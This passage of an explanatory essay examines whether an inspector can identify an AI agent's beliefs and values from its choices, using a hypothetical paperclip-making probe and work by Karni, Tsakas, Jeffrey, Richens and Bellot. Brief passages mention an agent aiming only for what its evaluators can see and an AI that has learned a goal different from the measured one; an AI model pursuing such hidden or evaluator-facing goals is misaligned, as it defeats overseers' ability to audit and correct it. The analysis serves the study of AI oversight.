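The economist Edi Karni disputes this. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, points out that π is unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms don't imply that utility is *state-independent* in this sense, and no choice between acts can test it. To see why, pick any positive number γ(s) for each state, and let E(γ) be the average of these numbers under π. Then define

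û(c, s) = u(c) / γ(s)  and  π̂(s) = π(s) × γ(s) / E(γ)

When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(s) cancels. Each act's expected utility is therefore its old value divided by E(γ), so the ranking of acts stays the same.

For the full-count agent, let γ be 2 for H1 and 4/7 for H2, which makes E(γ) equal to 1:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
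| Value of a paperclip if H1 is true | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a paperclip if H2 is true | 1 | 1.75 |
| Launch | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Bench | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 10 |

The rescaled agent values every paperclip less if space continues, including those on the bench, whereas the half-count agent discounts only the hidden ones. These two agents could be distinguished in Savage's theory, because it includes acts such as "20 paperclips on the bench if H1 is true, and none otherwise". The full-count and rescaled agents both value that act at 6, and the half-count agent values it at 12. But nobody can offer it, since the paperclips on the bench would reveal that H1 was true. The inspector therefore has even less evidence than Savage's theory allows.

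New evidence wouldn't help tell the agents apart, even if there could be any. Suppose the agents saw something four times as likely under H1 as under H2. The probability of H1 would rise to 12/19 in the original version and 6/7 in the rescaled one. A launch would then be worth 63.2 and the bench 10 in the original version, compared with 42.9 and 6.8 in the rescaled one. The ratio is about 6.3 in both cases, so the agents still choose alike. Karni proves that this holds for any evidence and any γ.

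### Why the difference matters

Assuming that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens can lead to a large error about what she believes. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An economist who made this assumption would conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovering. But she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. If his employer would renew his contract only if his chance of recovery were above 80%, it would make the wrong decision by relying on the economist's figure.

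Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (quoted in Tsakas).

Some theorists have replied that this isn't a problem, because every version of the probabilities and utilities predicts the same choices. That reply is good enough for someone who only wants to predict choices among the acts already considered, but the inspector also wants to know what the agent will do if the engineers later correct its beliefs about physics. If they reset *p* to 0.15, the full-count agent values a launch at 15 and still launches, while the half-count agent values it at 7.5 and stays at the bench.

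Tsakas's *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) considers it reasonable to assume state-independence only if we are confident that the agent has no stakes in which state is true. It is not enough that a paperclip is the same object whatever lies past the horizon. An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), adds that choices can show whether some state-independent description fits them, but not whether that description is true.

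Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband has a 0.5 probability of getting a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets on which it was reveal her real beliefs. Say they show that she would give the placebo a probability of 0.25 if he recovered and 0.5625 if he didn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 0.5, so her overall probability of recovery in the trial is 0.2. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1, which was her belief before anybody mentioned a trial.

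This can't work for the probe. To settle bets that depend on whether H1 is true, we would need an observable proxy correlated with H1. Such a proxy would be evidence about H1, and there is no such evidence.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) offers a different solution, for people who can influence the outcomes they bet on. For example, someone might diet to avoid a heart attack and also buy health insurance. Some bets pay exactly enough to offset how good or bad each outcome is in itself, and under Karni's axioms a person's choices reveal which bets these are. Identifying these bets fixes the utility scale across outcomes, and therefore the probabilities. The probe agent can't influence whether space continues past the horizon, and again nobody could settle the bets.

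### Trading probability against desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in *The Logic of Decision*, drops the division between states and consequences. As *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains, Savage puts probabilities on states and utilities on consequences, while Jeffrey puts both on possible worlds. A proposition such as "the probe makes paperclips" has a probability P and a *desirability*, which is how welcome the news would be. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives Jeffrey's rule for two propositions A and B that can't both be true:

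Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

Bolker (1967) set out the conditions under which such numbers exist and how far a ranking of propositions determines them. The framework is usually called *Jeffrey–Bolker*.

A ranking doesn't determine the numbers completely. Let Q(A) be P(A) × Des(A). By Jeffrey's rule, the Q of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their Qs, just as with probabilities. We can therefore mix some Q into the probabilities. Let P′ = *d*P + *c*Q, and keep Q as it is. The new desirability of a proposition is Q/P′, or

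Des / (*d* + *c* × Des)

If *d* is positive and the denominator is positive for every possible world, the new desirability rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking of propositions does not change.

Suppose the full-count agent thinks it equally likely to launch or to stay, so the average desirability is 20. With *c* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.8, the new probabilities add up to 1:

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
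|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, H1 true | 0.15 | 10 | 0.135 | 11.1 |
| Bench, H2 true | 0.35 | 10 | 0.315 | 11.1 |
| Launch, H1 true | 0.15 | 100 | 0.27 | 55.6 |
| Launch, H2 true | 0.35 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

Launching is now worth 27.3 and the bench 11.1, so the agent still launches. But the probability it assigns to H1 if it launches has risen from 0.3 to 0.49, and the value it assigns to the 100 paperclips has dropped to compensate. With other choices of *c* and *d*, we could bring that probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

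An inspector can exclude the new numbers by assuming that launching is not evidence about whether space continues. Under the new numbers, launching is evidence for H1, whose probability is still 0.3 if the agent stays at the bench. The assumption requires *c* to be 0, which restores the original 0.3. It is sensible, but it is about the agent's beliefs, so the inspector did not get it from the ranking.

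The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, represents these trades as rotations of vectors. He thinks they match our experience of some "wiggle room" between probability and preference. The more familiar von Neumann-Morgenstern theory has no such room, because it takes the probabilities as given and requires preferences about every possible set of them. Jeffrey's theory requires only preferences that go with the agent's present beliefs.

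In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against *reductive utility*, the view that utility must be a function of a complete, lowest-level description of the world. An agent could instead value propositions directly. Mennen's U is reductive in this sense because it takes a whole program as its input. If Demski is right, an agent may care about hidden paperclips without having any such function for an inspector to find.

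Jeffrey's framework gives the inspector's question a clear meaning. An agent cares about hidden paperclips if it ranks "the probe left and made 100 paperclips" above "the probe left and made none". Changing *c* and *d* cannot reverse this ranking. But no action lets the agent choose between those two propositions, so its behaviour never shows how it ranks them.

### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

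*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its actions can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

Suppose a press makes a usable paperclip on 35% of tries. The inspector tells the agent to do one of two things: pull the left lever and then have at most *k* of the next 20 tries succeed, or pull the right lever and then have more than *k* succeed. The levers only show which outcome the agent is aiming for. The chance of at most 6 successes is 42%, so a perfect agent pulls the right lever when *k* = 6. The chance of at most 7 is 60%, so it pulls the left lever when *k* = 7. The inspector sees the agent change levers at *k* = 7 and estimates the press's success rate as 7/20, or 35%.

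A real agent makes mistakes. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the inspector's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.35, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, this is about 0.07. Agents that plan only one step ahead can behave perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' trained agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average.

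The method avoids Karni's problem because the inspector chooses the goal. It also recovers the true probabilities, whereas Savage's theorem gives only the beliefs that would explain someone's choices. Richens and colleagues note that we might be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model.

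But the theorem doesn't cover the probe. It assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, and an agent that observes everything and can get from any state to any other. Here, the agent can't see past the horizon, undo a launch, or turn a world where H1 is true into one where H2 is. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption that the agent sees everything, and allows it to choose at random if δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent can do as well as possible by picking one of the two levers and then acting at random, so it only has to know which half of the goal is more likely to come true. The goals refer to the true states, and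 the agent may achieve one without finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all.

An inspector could apply this idea by giving the agent the goal of either launching the probe and having 100 paperclips exist past the horizon, or spinning a wheel and having it stop on red. An agent with *p* = 0.3 launches if red covers a fifth of the wheel and spins if red covers two-fifths. The inspector could find *p* by adjusting how much of the wheel is red, then divide the 30 from the first test by *p* to get the value of the paperclips.

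But this works only if the agent pursues the goal as stated, including paperclips past the horizon, and that is close to what the inspector was trying to find out. An agent that aimed only for what its evaluators could see would never choose the launch. Nobody could check that the agent was competent at such goals either, because nobody would know when it had achieved one.

### Predicting an agent somewhere new

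In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well we can predict an agent's choices in a situation where we haven't seen it act. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model of the world, and that we can see the utility it gets. They also assume that the model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where we watched the agent.

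In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It will now advise patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well. Under the first, treatment 1 helps 80% of these new patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. We don't know which model the AI has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

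Sometimes the data exclude at least one decision under every model that fits them, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this happens. We are more likely to be able to exclude a decision if the new situation was common in the old data or if the AI is grounded in several settings. If the AI knows that something about the setting has changed but not how, we can't exclude any decision.

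The probe's crucial assumption is that we can see the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned a goal different from the one we measure, and say that we can infer nothing about its choices in a new setting without some assumption linking the two. In the medical example, they assume that whenever the measured result is good, the AI's own goal is met at least 90% of the time. The resulting limits are somewhat looser than before, and if the 90% falls to 0, they rule nothing out. An inspector could defend a figure like 90% for paperclips on the bench by checking trays, but past the horizon there is no measured result to link to the agent's goal.

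### An audit with the code open

An inspector who can edit the agent's code need not rely on choices that the world happens to offer. The inspector can change one part of the implementation at a time, keep all the agent's observations the same, and recalculate what the agent would do. The table shows the results for the three agents from the start of the section, listing the value of launching and then the value of the bench. The added hypothesis is H3 from the discussion of priors, in which 1,000 paperclips already exist past the horizon and the probe would destroy them.

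| Change | Full-count | Half-count | Fixed-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 10: launches | 30, 10: launches | 30, 10: launches |
| A new reference machine makes H1's program 2 bits longer | 9.7, 10: stays | 13.6, 10: launches | 30, 10: launches |
| Add 30 to the utility of every outcome | 60, 40: launches | 60, 40: launches | 60, 40: launches |
| Put a trimmed program of equal length in place of H1's full program | 0, 10: stays | 0, 10: stays | 30, 10: launches |
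| Move a probability of 0.03 from H2 to H3 | 30, 40: stays | 30, 25: launches | 30, 10: launches |

Changing the reference machine shows how much the agent's choice depends on the prior. The full-count agent is two bits away from staying at the bench, and the half-count agent is three. If a bit or two matters, the engineers should at least know that their choice of machine decides what the agent does. The fixed-value agent doesn't react to the change because its engineer has already built a probability into the 30.

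Adding a constant to the utility function should never change the agent's behaviour, and here it doesn't. If it did, the inspector should look for hypotheses that stop making predictions, because the agent may assign utility 0 to a history that breaks off, whatever constant the engineer adds to the others.

The trimmed program predicts the same observations as the full one, so swapping them can't change the behaviour of an agent that values only its observations. If the behaviour does change, the utility function depends on something else in the program, but that may only be how the program stores things. The inspector should therefore also try an equivalent version of the full program that stores one paperclip and a list of 100 positions. If the agent also stays at the bench with this version, its identification rule is detecting a storage format rather than paperclips.

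Adding the extra hypothesis, H3, tests whether the agent cares about hidden paperclips it didn't make, and how much. The half-count agent counts the 1,000 paperclips as 500, so H3 must be twice as probable to stop it launching as to stop the full-count agent. The test also shows how easily a possibility the engineers left out could have changed the decision.

Karni's argument still partly applies to this audit. If the code contained the rescaled agent's numbers, with a probability of 0.6 and paperclips worth 0.5 or 1.75, then under the longer program the agent would value a launch at 13.6 and the bench at 14.1. It would stay at the bench, like the full-count agent, because two extra bits change the odds in the same way as evidence does. The inspector can tell the two agents apart by setting the probability to a chosen figure. At 0.2, the full-count agent values launching at 20 and the bench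 at 10, while the rescaled agent values them at 10 and 15. But this test assumes that the number labelled "probability" in the code is the agent's belief.

An inspector also needs to be able to edit the agent's beliefs and values separately. A trained network usually has no list of programs and no line of code that specifies what a paperclip is worth, and training it further may change its beliefs and values at the same time.
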